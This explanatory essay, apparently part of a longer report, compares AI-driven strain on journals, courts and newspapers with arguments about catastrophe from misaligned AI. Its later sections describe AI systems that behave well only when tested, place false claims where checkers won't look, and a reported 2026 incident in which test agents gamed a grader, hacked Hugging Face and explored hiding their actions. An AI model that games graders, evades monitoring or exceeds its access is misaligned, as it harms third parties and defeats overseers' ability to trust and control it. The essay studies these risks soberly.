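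Some losses are permanent. If no reporter goes to a council meeting, nobody can later ask the questions a reporter would have asked there. Laboratories discard samples, and witnesses forget. A litigant who loses because of a misdescribed precedent may find out only after the deadline for an appeal.

Trust could be slow to return even where checking recovers, because readers can't see how much checking is done. A newspaper that rehired its fact-checkers would look much as it did without them, so it would have to find a way to show readers that it was checking its facts again.

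## Whether institutions can make checking cheaper or submission costlier

The damage builds up only if institutions leave their checks roughly as they are. Journals, courts and newspapers can change how they work, and LLMs can both read and write manuscripts. In terms of Ma's condition, institutions can reduce the work of checking each item by automating checks, or reduce the number of items by making it harder to submit. Records of where a text came from might also help them decide what to check first.

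### Looking up references automatically

The easiest check to automate is whether a cited paper or court decision exists, though the software also wrongly flags some genuine ones. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of biomedical references, told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*) that false alarms were his team's hardest technical problem. The team used an LLM for a first screening and people to verify the results, and reached 91% accuracy. The team checked 125 million references and found roughly 4,000 invented ones. A program that wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of the genuine references would have raised about 125,000 false alarms.

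A single journal has an easier job. If a paper has 50 references and the program wrongly flags 2% of them, the editor gets one false alarm and can ask the author for a link or a copy. An honest author needs a few minutes to answer, though one who cites old books or small local journals will get more of these queries. An author who invented the reference can't supply either, but can replace it with a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

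The check works best on the final version. Topaz told the same interviewer that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references himself, but a journal editor still found a fake one the chatbot had added.

Someone also has to act on what a check finds. Publishers had corrected or retracted only a few of the papers that Topaz's team flagged, and none of those corrections or retractions dealt with the fake references, according to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

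Checking whether a real source says what an author claims is harder. Undark's *Scientific Journals Need Dedicated Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes about 20 papers, some older than ChatGPT, that credit the World Health Organization and the US Environmental Protection Agency with drinking-water limits for metals such as lithium and potassium. According to the chemist Brett Pollard and his colleagues, neither body ever set such limits. They looked at the original sources only after noticing that the numbers differed between papers. Anyone can search the agencies' websites, but it took people who knew the field to suspect an error.

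### Finding errors inside a manuscript

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an LLM-based checker on published AI papers. Human researchers examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). When the researchers planted 90 errors, the checker found 60% of them, doing better on formulas (67%) than on ordinary text (56%). The human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive.

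For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Between March and June 2026, he gave the papers to general-purpose LLMs and two commercial review tools. The table shows five of the eleven systems he ranked.

| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
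| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. A careful referee would probably have asked about it, because authors can leave out the measures that didn't work.

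These percentages depend on which errors the researcher chooses to plant. The LLMs caught nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he made the errors subtler. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Litvak cites another group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and got a similar result, with its best system finding 71.6% of the errors.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and many of those that didn't match a planted error may have been correct, since the original papers also had faults. At five minutes per comment, an editor would need more than four hours to check them, nearly as long as the five-hour review in the earlier example of a journal with limited referee time. Pooling all eleven systems finds more errors but also produces 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. The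 checker in *To Err Is Human* reported only about five mistakes per paper, which would take less than half an hour to check.

Real errors are a better test than planted ones, but they are harder to score. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses errors that authors acknowledged or that led to a retraction. It warns that an LLM can point to the right theorem for an irrelevant reason, or report a genuine error that nobody had noticed. It recommends that experts review what the models flag, which again takes their time.

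### AI reviews at conferences

Journals and conferences have begun to use these tools anyway. Litvak notes that two leading economics associations have agreed to use Refine.ink's assessments in handling submissions. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave authors LLM-written reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people surveyed about that trial preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including how well they identified technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

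At ICLR 2025, an AI system gave referees feedback on their draft reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. This use seems fairly safe because the referee still has to judge the paper and can ignore bad advice.

Baumann and colleagues object to letting an LLM write the review. They compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores is usually more reliable. The conference also based its decisions partly on the human scores, and those decisions don't show which papers were sound.

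AI reviews were also more alike. In a simulation with 60 papers, one model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of them, while no comparable phrase appeared in even 1% of ICLR's own reviews. A second AI review may therefore add less than a second human one. In July, Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that Baumann and colleagues had found that rewording a paper could raise its AI scores without improving the science.

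That makes AI scores a poor basis for accepting papers, but it matters less for tools that report specific errors. If a tool reports that a percentage doesn't match its table, the editor can check the table, however well the author writes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole argument. The author writes the theorem and its proof in the formal language of a program such as Lean. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the basic rules or something already proved, so a proof with a missing step fails.

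To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first defines a number as even if it equals 2*k*, with *k* a whole number. If the two numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*, their sum is 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), and *k* + *m* is a whole number, so the sum is even. Lean checks each of these steps. But if the author had mistakenly allowed *k* to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, and Lean would still accept the proof even though the theorem would be worthless. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions.

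This is usually much less work than reading the proof, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the steps in between. Ma mentions that mathematicians used Lean to check a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and divided the work so that even non-experts could help. Each contributor could prove one small part, and the program checked that the parts fitted together.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each one by hand, the whole collection would take nearly 29,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 15 people. If every manuscript had a complete Lean proof and a specialist needed two hours to check each formal statement, the total would fall to 1,444 hours. Referees would still have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs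 by hand, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI said those results could contain errors. Lean also can't show which theorems are new or interesting.

Most fields have no equivalent because their conclusions depend on facts outside the text. A program can recalculate an average from a table of blood pressures, but it can't check whether a nurse measured them. Good judges disagree about whether an old judgment supports a lawyer's point, because that is a question of interpretation. And a reporter can quote a source accurately even when the source is lying.

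### Ma's blueprints

Ma proposes a partial substitute for other fields. Authors would submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that breaks the argument into claims, evidence and assumptions and shows which of them support or contradict which. The paper would still provide the narrative, but a referee wouldn't have to reconstruct the argument from it.

In the earlier example of a habit linked to a disease, the blueprint might contain the claim that the habit raises the risk, a table of survey results as evidence, and the assumption that people with the habit don't differ from others in relevant ways. A referee who suspects that people with the habit smoke more could attach that objection to the assumption, and the author would have to answer it there. Another referee could check only the statistics. Simple software can also flag a claim that is marked as supported but has no evidence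 attached.

But the software can't judge whether the evidence is good. A blueprint doesn't show whether the data are invented, or whether the author tested 950 other pairs of habit and disease and left them out. An author can hide the weakest part of an argument inside one large box. Ma acknowledges most of these limits and says that blueprints don't address whether a result is new or important. Some research, such as ethnography, may not fit the format.

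It is also unclear whether blueprints would make submitting a paper more work. Ma expects AI systems to do much of the work of preparing blueprints, which would help honest authors adopt the format. But an LLM could then produce a plausible blueprint for a worthless paper just as easily. The benefit therefore has to come from faster checking, which Ma calls a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested. A simple test would be to plant errors in a paper, give it to two groups of referees, only one of which also gets the blueprint, and compare how many errors each group finds per hour.

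### Limits on what arXiv accepts

*Attention Authors* (2025) extended arXiv's peer-review requirement for computer science surveys to position papers, which argue for a view. According to The Decoder, neither was ever an official content type on arXiv, but moderators had allowed some. The rule delays good surveys, and an author can try to get round it by adding a small experiment and calling the result a research paper. It also moves checking from arXiv's moderators to journal and conference referees, who are short of time too.

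Cohen (2026), the director of SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to reduce its moderators' workload. The policy was easy to enforce, but it excluded good research along with bad.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a cap of two submissions per person per month, which applies to every field. Announcing the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls it a stopgap. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to nearly 9,000 support requests. Boboris writes that before AI there was an obvious limit to how many independent papers a person could produce, so moderators could pick out anyone far above it. This supports Ma's claim that the effort of writing acted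 as a filter, at least against people submitting extreme numbers of papers.

The Insider reports that papers rejected by moderators also count towards the cap. An author with ten weak manuscripts has to choose two to send that month, and a rejection uses up one of those two places. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If 1,000 people each submitted one paper in a month and another 20 submitted ten each, the cap would reduce the total from 1,200 to 1,040. It would not limit growth that comes from more people submitting one paper each.

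The cap could delay honest work when one person uploads papers for a large laboratory. But each paper counts only against the uploader's allowance, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to spread submissions among co-authors. People who mass-produce papers can do the same if they have enough names to submit under.

arXiv's requirement that authors include an English version of the full paper may be a better bargain. Physics Today reports that the growth in submissions and the arrival of free, adequate translation software both prompted it. Authors can now translate a paper with little effort, and moderators save time, though a bad translation could make sound work look careless.

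### Fees, identity checks and penalties

A fee can deter weak submissions even though everyone pays the same amount, because weak papers are less likely to be accepted. Suppose a publication is worth $1,000 to its author. In the earlier screening example, careful referees accept 90% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones, so submitting a sound paper is worth $900 and submitting an unsound one is worth $100. A $150 fee would deter only the unsound submissions. But if overloaded referees start to accept 20% of unsound papers, submitting one is worth $200, and the fee no longer deters anybody. So a fee protects referees' time only if they are already checking well.

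Fees also exclude researchers without grants. Journals can waive the fee for them, but people who falsely claim hardship can then avoid paying too. A paper mill can pass the fee on to its customers. In United States federal courts, starting a civil case costs $405, and judges can waive the fee for people who can't afford it. Further motions are usually free to file, so the fee doesn't discourage the extra paperwork that Shah and Levy found in pro se cases.

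A cap or a ban works only if people can't open another account. arXiv requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established researcher, which is harder for people who work outside universities. Someone determined may still find a friend or a careless colleague to endorse them. In journalism, a strict identity check could do harm, because an employee may reveal a failed safety test only if she can stay anonymous.

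In May 2026, arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated material without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions, and that a section chair must confirm it. Authors can appeal, and after the ban they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the penalty is largely meant to stop people from repeatedly submitting terrible papers (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day).

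The ban should make authors look up their references, which takes little effort. It won't catch anyone who removes the obvious traces of AI use before submitting. arXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper, so a co-author who trusted a colleague's literature review could also be banned. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) raises doubts about whether arXiv's staff can enforce such rules at scale.

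Some judges have also issued orders about AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a legal database. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule but decided against it in 2024. Lawyers already vouch for their briefs by signing them, so such an order may serve mainly as a reminder. A careless lawyer can still sign the certificate without checking. There is also a risk to litigants without lawyers, who may not know about the order and could have honest filings rejected.

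### Recording where a text came from

Disclosure rules require almost nothing from institutions, but very few papers include a disclosure. The rules depend on the honesty of the people whose work most needs checking, and an author who admits to using an LLM may face more suspicion than one who uses it without saying so.

AI-text detectors don't depend on authors' honesty, but they don't measure whether the work is sound. If *Organization Science* had rejected every abstract with an AI score above 30%, its editors would have had a quarter fewer manuscripts to read but would have lost 11% of the papers they invited authors to revise. Once authors knew the rule, some would have rewritten their abstracts until they passed.

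ICML, another machine-learning conference, used hidden watermarks instead. In 2026, some of its referees agreed not to use LLMs, and the organisers watermarked the PDF files of papers to detect those who used them anyway. Baumann and colleagues report that the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers, around 2% of submissions, as a result. Rejecting a referee's own paper also punishes her co-authors. And the watermarks can't detect a referee who reads the paper herself and then describes it to a chatbot.

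A provenance record is attached to a file and describes where it came from. For example, a camera can digitally sign a photograph so that an editor can later confirm which device took it and whether anyone has changed the file. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for technical systems of this kind to support trust in AI-generated knowledge. Provenance records are less useful for prose, because anyone can retype a text or paste it into a new file without its record. And if most honest authors have no record, an editor can infer very little from a missing one.

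Records could be more useful for checking the evidence behind a text than for checking the text itself. If laboratory instruments digitally signed and dated each measurement, an author would find it harder to invent a dataset. She could still put the wrong sample in the instrument, and laboratories with old equipment would have no signed data.

### Whether checking will catch up

Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect a comprehensive audit of the literature to uncover some outright fraud and far more ordinary errors. If they are right that AI will soon be able to do such an audit, the imbalance between writing and checking is temporary. But an early attempt to find honest mistakes in papers with LLMs, the Black Spatula project, quickly became far more complicated than its organiser expected, according to FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers*.

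Ma gives two reasons why better AI won't restore the balance by itself. The first is that some authors will keep using worse models, but this reason holds only if checking papers still takes a lot of effort. An accurate checker that took little effort to use could catch bad papers whichever model wrote them, and the cruder ones should be easier to catch.

Ma's second reason is that a checker has to work through every paper separately, while an improvement in writing lets one person produce many more papers. However, the main burden is now the time people need to decide which of the program's comments are right, rather than the price of running it. At 30 cents per paper, GPT-5.5 could read all 40,363 of arXiv's September submissions for about $12,000. People would need less time to judge its comments if false alarms became rare. Ma's reasons therefore don't rule out that checking will catch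 up.

A more lasting obstacle is that some questions can't be answered from the text at all.

| Question | What would settle it | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited paper or case exist? | A database search | Settle it in most cases |
| Does the proof follow? | A formal proof | Settle it if someone writes one |
| Do the results match the tables? | The paper itself | Find many errors, with some false alarms |
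| Does the precedent support the point? | Legal judgment | Suggest problems for a lawyer to check |
| Did the experiment happen as described? | Laboratory records or a repeat experiment | Point out inconsistencies |
| Is the unnamed source telling the truth? | Documents or an independent witness | Search public records |

In the screening example, a venue facing 1,700 unsound papers and hurried referees could keep its old standard only by letting through about 4% of those papers. Suppose each unsound paper contains one fatal error visible in the text, and an AI checker finds 71% of these errors with no false alarms. If the editor rejects every paper the checker flags and the referees still pass 20% of the unsound papers that remain, only about 6% of the original 1,700 get through. The sound share of accepted papers rises from 43% to 72%, close to the original 79%. A checker that finds 93%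 of the errors would raise it to 91%.

Suppose that half of the unsound papers have no visible error, because their data are invented or their authors left out the tests that failed. The checker that finds 71% of visible errors then raises the sound share only to 54%, and one that finds all of them raises it only to 60%. Better AI helps, but the venue remains far below its old standard. Ma's conclusion holds for these papers, though for a different reason from the two Ma gives. Nobody knows what share of unsound papers have no visible error, and it probably varies a great deal between fields.

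An institution can respond by asking to see more of the evidence. A journal could require the original data, the code and a plan registered before the study, and a newspaper could ask for a document itself instead of a description of it. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition for a useful signal, because a researcher who did the experiment already has the data, while one who didn't has to invent them. But honest researchers sometimes can't share patient records, and LLMs may make it easier to produce convincing fake data as well as text.

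## How the argument compares with catastrophe from misaligned AI

Cheap AI-generated text can weaken journals, courts and newspapers even if no AI system has aims of its own. The more familiar worry is that AI systems with such aims might become too powerful for people to stop.

### The misalignment argument in steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a careful version of this argument, with six premises about what could happen by 2070. Condensed into four steps, it runs:

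1. It becomes possible to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would gain them. There are strong incentives to build them.
2. It is much harder to build such a system so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build one that sometimes does but still looks worth using.
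3. Some of the systems that people put to use do seek power, because of problems with their objectives, and cause enormous damage. (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth.)
4. People fail to correct the problem, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses control.

Carlsmith counts the last outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

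The argument for catastrophe from misaligned AI doesn't assume that an AI system would hate anyone. Suppose a company tells a system to increase the company's profits. More money, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off would all help, so a system that plans well has a reason to seek them even though the company never asked for them. But not every capable system must behave this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that whether one does depends on the system and on the limits people place on it.

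Carlsmith contrasts the danger from misaligned AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup, whereas a misaligned system that plans could work against every attempt to stop it. False references are more like the contamination, since they stay in the literature until somebody removes them.

Some people support the argument by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how they build AI systems.

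The third step is more plausible if a system can detect when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, lists this ability as a precondition. A system that could distinguish training from real use could behave well in training and differently in use, so good test results would prove little.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. The probability that a chain of premises holds is very sensitive to small changes in how likely each premise seems. If each of six premises had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%.

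Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, are far more confident. They consider a conflict between humans and superintelligent AI nearly inevitable, and think humans would lose it as easily as the best human chess players lose to computers. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they see loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI. *Book Review*, by a reader who mostly agrees with them, explains the title as the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, though the reviewer would add "probably" to that claim.

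The two claims are logically closer than they sound, because Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that nobody builds such a system by 2070. For example, if the chance of its being built is 50% and the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, then the chance of catastrophe if it is built is 20%, which is still far from "everyone dies".

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario fits this definition. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

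In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers a permanent collapse. That event could be one that a healthier society would have survived. Kasirzadeh says the disruptions come from many AI systems, none of them superintelligent, and spread through particular parts of society before they begin to reinforce one another.

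She illustrates this with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers get into people's homes through their refrigerators, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story includes the "erosion of shared verification mechanisms", which is very close to thinning.

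But thinning contributes only a small part of the harm in this scenario. Without the cyberattack, the engineered diseases and the mass unemployment, the result would be a world with less reliable research, rulings and news. That would be a serious loss, but Kasirzadeh gives no reason to think it would end civilisation by itself.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but weaker evidence that it can cause permanent collapse, since most of those economies recovered.

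Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to monitor for early warning signs, and suggests computer simulations as a next step. Until someone finds such signs, it is hard to say what would count against the accumulative hypothesis, because a decade without a collapse could mean either that society is coping or that the damage is still building up.

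### Slow ways to lose control

Misaligned AI could cause a slow catastrophe as well as a sudden one, so speed does not reliably distinguish it from the harm done by weakened institutions. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano rejects the image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half of the essay, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and the result is a catastrophe in slow motion. In the second half, patterns of behaviour arise in training because they tend to expand their own influence, and they can come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown.

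In the slow version, for example, a health ministry might use AI systems to shorten the average wait for an operation, because waiting times are easy to measure. The systems could learn that the average falls if doctors never put difficult patients on the list. If officials see only the average, they may think the systems are succeeding and give them more to run. Each decision would be small, and the ministry might still reverse any one of them.

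In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano describes how that possibility could disappear. He imagines people handing work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to undo the change.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) leaves out power-seeking altogether. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have to attract human workers and please human customers. If AI does nearly all the work better, firms will have less reason to do either. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies will also depend less on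 its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might be unable to stop this even if they wanted to. A firm that keeps humans in charge would lose business to one that doesn't, and the winners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable for a long time even as their share of economic decisions shrank. In the worst case, they would no longer be able to afford land, energy or food.

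The researchers mention that similar arguments could apply to research and law. A thinning journal still depends on human referees, who have too little time. In the disempowerment scenario, AI systems at a journal would instead write the papers, check them and decide what to study next. The checking might be so good that the journal published very few errors, but people would have lost their influence over its purpose.

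This argument depends on AI replacing human thought across nearly the whole economy, which no earlier technology did. The long stability of labour's share of income suggests that workers have always found new roles. Kulveit and colleagues answer that past machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could also take over the more complex jobs that displaced workers used to move into. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even then, handing over work doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide and a realistic way to take the work back.

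### The two arguments side by side

| | Thinning institutions | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People produce more plausible text than others can check | AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended |
| Capability needed | LLMs that already exist | Systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks |
| Speed | Years or decades | Anything from a sudden takeover to decades |
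| Severity | Many people affected, mostly to a moderate degree | Up to human extinction |
| Reversibility | Often possible, but lost skills take years to rebuild | Possible early on, impossible after a permanent loss of control |
| Evidence | Counts and audits of papers, filings and articles | A few real incidents, plus extrapolation |
| Who can act | Thousands of editors, judges, publishers and authors | Mainly AI companies and governments |

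Gradual disempowerment only partly fits either category. It ends in the same loss of control as a misalignment catastrophe, but it could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Better models could relieve the pressure on journals by making manuscripts easier to check, but they would also bring the world closer to the first step of the misalignment argument. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, there would be little reason to fear a takeover, but journals would probably still struggle with their submissions.

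Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when recovery is impossible. Unreliable research could easily affect more than a tenth of humanity, because nearly everyone depends on medicine, but most people would be only slightly worse off. The number of people affected is therefore a poor measure of how severe thinning is unless it is combined with how much each person loses.

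The difference in who can act leads to different policies. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, including international monitoring of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules. For accumulative risks, she suggests a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. That network would handle thinning, since no single authority could check every journal, court and newspaper.

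Central control may not last, though it looks simpler because fewer people have to be persuaded. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay mostly about the misuse of AI. They argue that nuclear controls work as well as they do because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather spend money making society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the United States government isn't known for doing well.

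A delay of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. It is useful if it gives a hospital time to repair its software, but it is unlikely to be enough if the danger is a system that nobody knows how to control. Resilience might not help much against such a system either.

### Two tests

One way to separate the two arguments is to imagine that LLMs never invented facts and did only what their users asked. Most of the false references in recent papers would disappear, along with nearly all the entries in Charlotin's database, the fabricated quotations in newspapers and most of the errors AI assistants make about the news.

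Many other harms would remain. *Organization Science* would still receive far more manuscripts than it used to. Authors could still publish chance correlations between habits and diseases while reporting every number correctly. A paper mill could make up its own data and have the LLM describe them faithfully. Employers would still learn little from a well-written application letter, and a person suing without a lawyer could still file three extra motions with almost no effort. The earlier screening example also didn't assume that an LLM had made anything up.

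Some problems might get worse. If Google's summaries were always right, readers would have even less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, more accurate advice makes people put less effort into learning. But an LLM that never invented anything would be a much better assistant for a referee, so checking would get easier too.

This test removes the harms that researchers have counted best, so counts of fabricated citations could fall to zero while thinning continued.

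Suppose instead that LLMs stay as they are, but checking is perfect, so journals publish no unsound papers, judges never rely on misdescribed cases, and every news report is true. This would help with misalignment, because people would know which safety methods work and which companies had lied about using them.

But much of the danger from misaligned AI would remain even if journals and courts checked every claim perfectly. An AI system can break into a computer network without submitting anything to an editor or a judge. Even if journals correctly reported that nobody knew how to build a safe superintelligence, a company racing its rivals might build an unsafe one. Referees can judge only the evidence that exists, so they could rightly accept a paper reporting that a system had behaved well in every test, even if the system later behaved differently. Perfect checking also would not stop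 gradual disempowerment, in which firms replace people because it is profitable, without anyone having misled them.

Either argument could be right even if the other were wrong. For example, a reader who thinks the paperclip scenario is absurd can still worry about peer review.

### When an AI's work misleads the people judging it

The two arguments overlap when people have to judge an AI system's work but can't check it properly. Developers often train systems by rewarding answers that a person or a program rates highly. If the rater can't distinguish a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards both equally. A system might then learn to produce convincing work instead of correct work. That would be a small case of misalignment, and it would have the same cause as the problem journals face, which is that work is easier to produce than to check.

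Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap for AI in general. They define it as

*G* = *C*_AI − *C*_control,

where *C*_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters and *C*_control for people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only a way of organising questions. As with Ma's condition for journals, a growing gap isn't dangerous as long as the controls still have a safe margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be too large.

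Errors are much harder to catch when the system producing them has adapted to the check. Suppose a company asks an AI system to test whether its next model is safe, and the system writes a report with 200 claims, of which 10 are false. A researcher has time to check 20. If she picks them at random, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. If she always checks the 20 claims in the summary, and training has rewarded reports whose errors lie elsewhere, she will find none.

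When a tired author uses an LLM to write a literature review, the false references usually aren't placed to get past a particular referee. A misaligned model, however, could put false claims where a researcher is unlikely to check. She can counter this by choosing which claims to check at random and keeping her choice secret, but this won't help with false claims that she can't recognise. Asking a second copy of the same model may not help either, because its judgement isn't independent of the first copy's.

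This overlap is probably most important inside AI companies. If these companies use AI systems for safety research, a person has to decide which results to believe, and a wrong decision could affect the next, more powerful system. Journals and courts are rarely involved at that stage, so doubling a journal's referees would make little difference.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Until recently, evidence for the misalignment argument came mostly from theory and laboratory tests. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the attack, which lasted several days, and alerted the FBI before anyone knew the attackers were not human.

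According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had ever solved. The agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages, worked out what kind of answer the automated grader would accept. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grader and cheat more convincingly. Hugging Face later had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

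The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* adds that OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and that some explored ways to conceal their actions. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Anthropic has also reported incidents in which its systems acted outside their limits.

Commentators disagree about what to call this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", while Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word treats software like a person and obscures the important issues. Either way, the behaviour fits the definition of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the puzzles without attacking another company.

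The evidence for the argument's four steps is uneven. The agents could plan, cooperate and hack, which is part of the first step, but they did not show that they could beat the best humans at strategy or persuasion. They pursued an aim that nobody intended, as in the second step, but it was a narrow one. On the third step, they gained unauthorized access, though mainly to get a better score, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The incident provides no evidence about the fourth step, because people regained control. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

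OpenAI's slowness to notice is more troubling. The New Indian Express reports that the company needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do, and no other monitoring was in place. A product in ordinary use would normally have more protection, but companies have to run such tests on their most capable systems, so these conditions will recur.

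Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days investigating and published a 91-page report. OpenAI was not legally required to let them investigate, and they had no access to the model itself. By contrast, anyone with access to a library could repeat much of the work on false references.

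Auditors could work out what share of biomedical papers cite works that don't exist, but nobody outside the companies can work out how often test runs go wrong, because only the companies know how many went by without trouble. It would also be misleading to treat the 700 out of 1,200 agents that joined in as a 58% rate of misbehavior, since the agents were sending one another messages and one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others.

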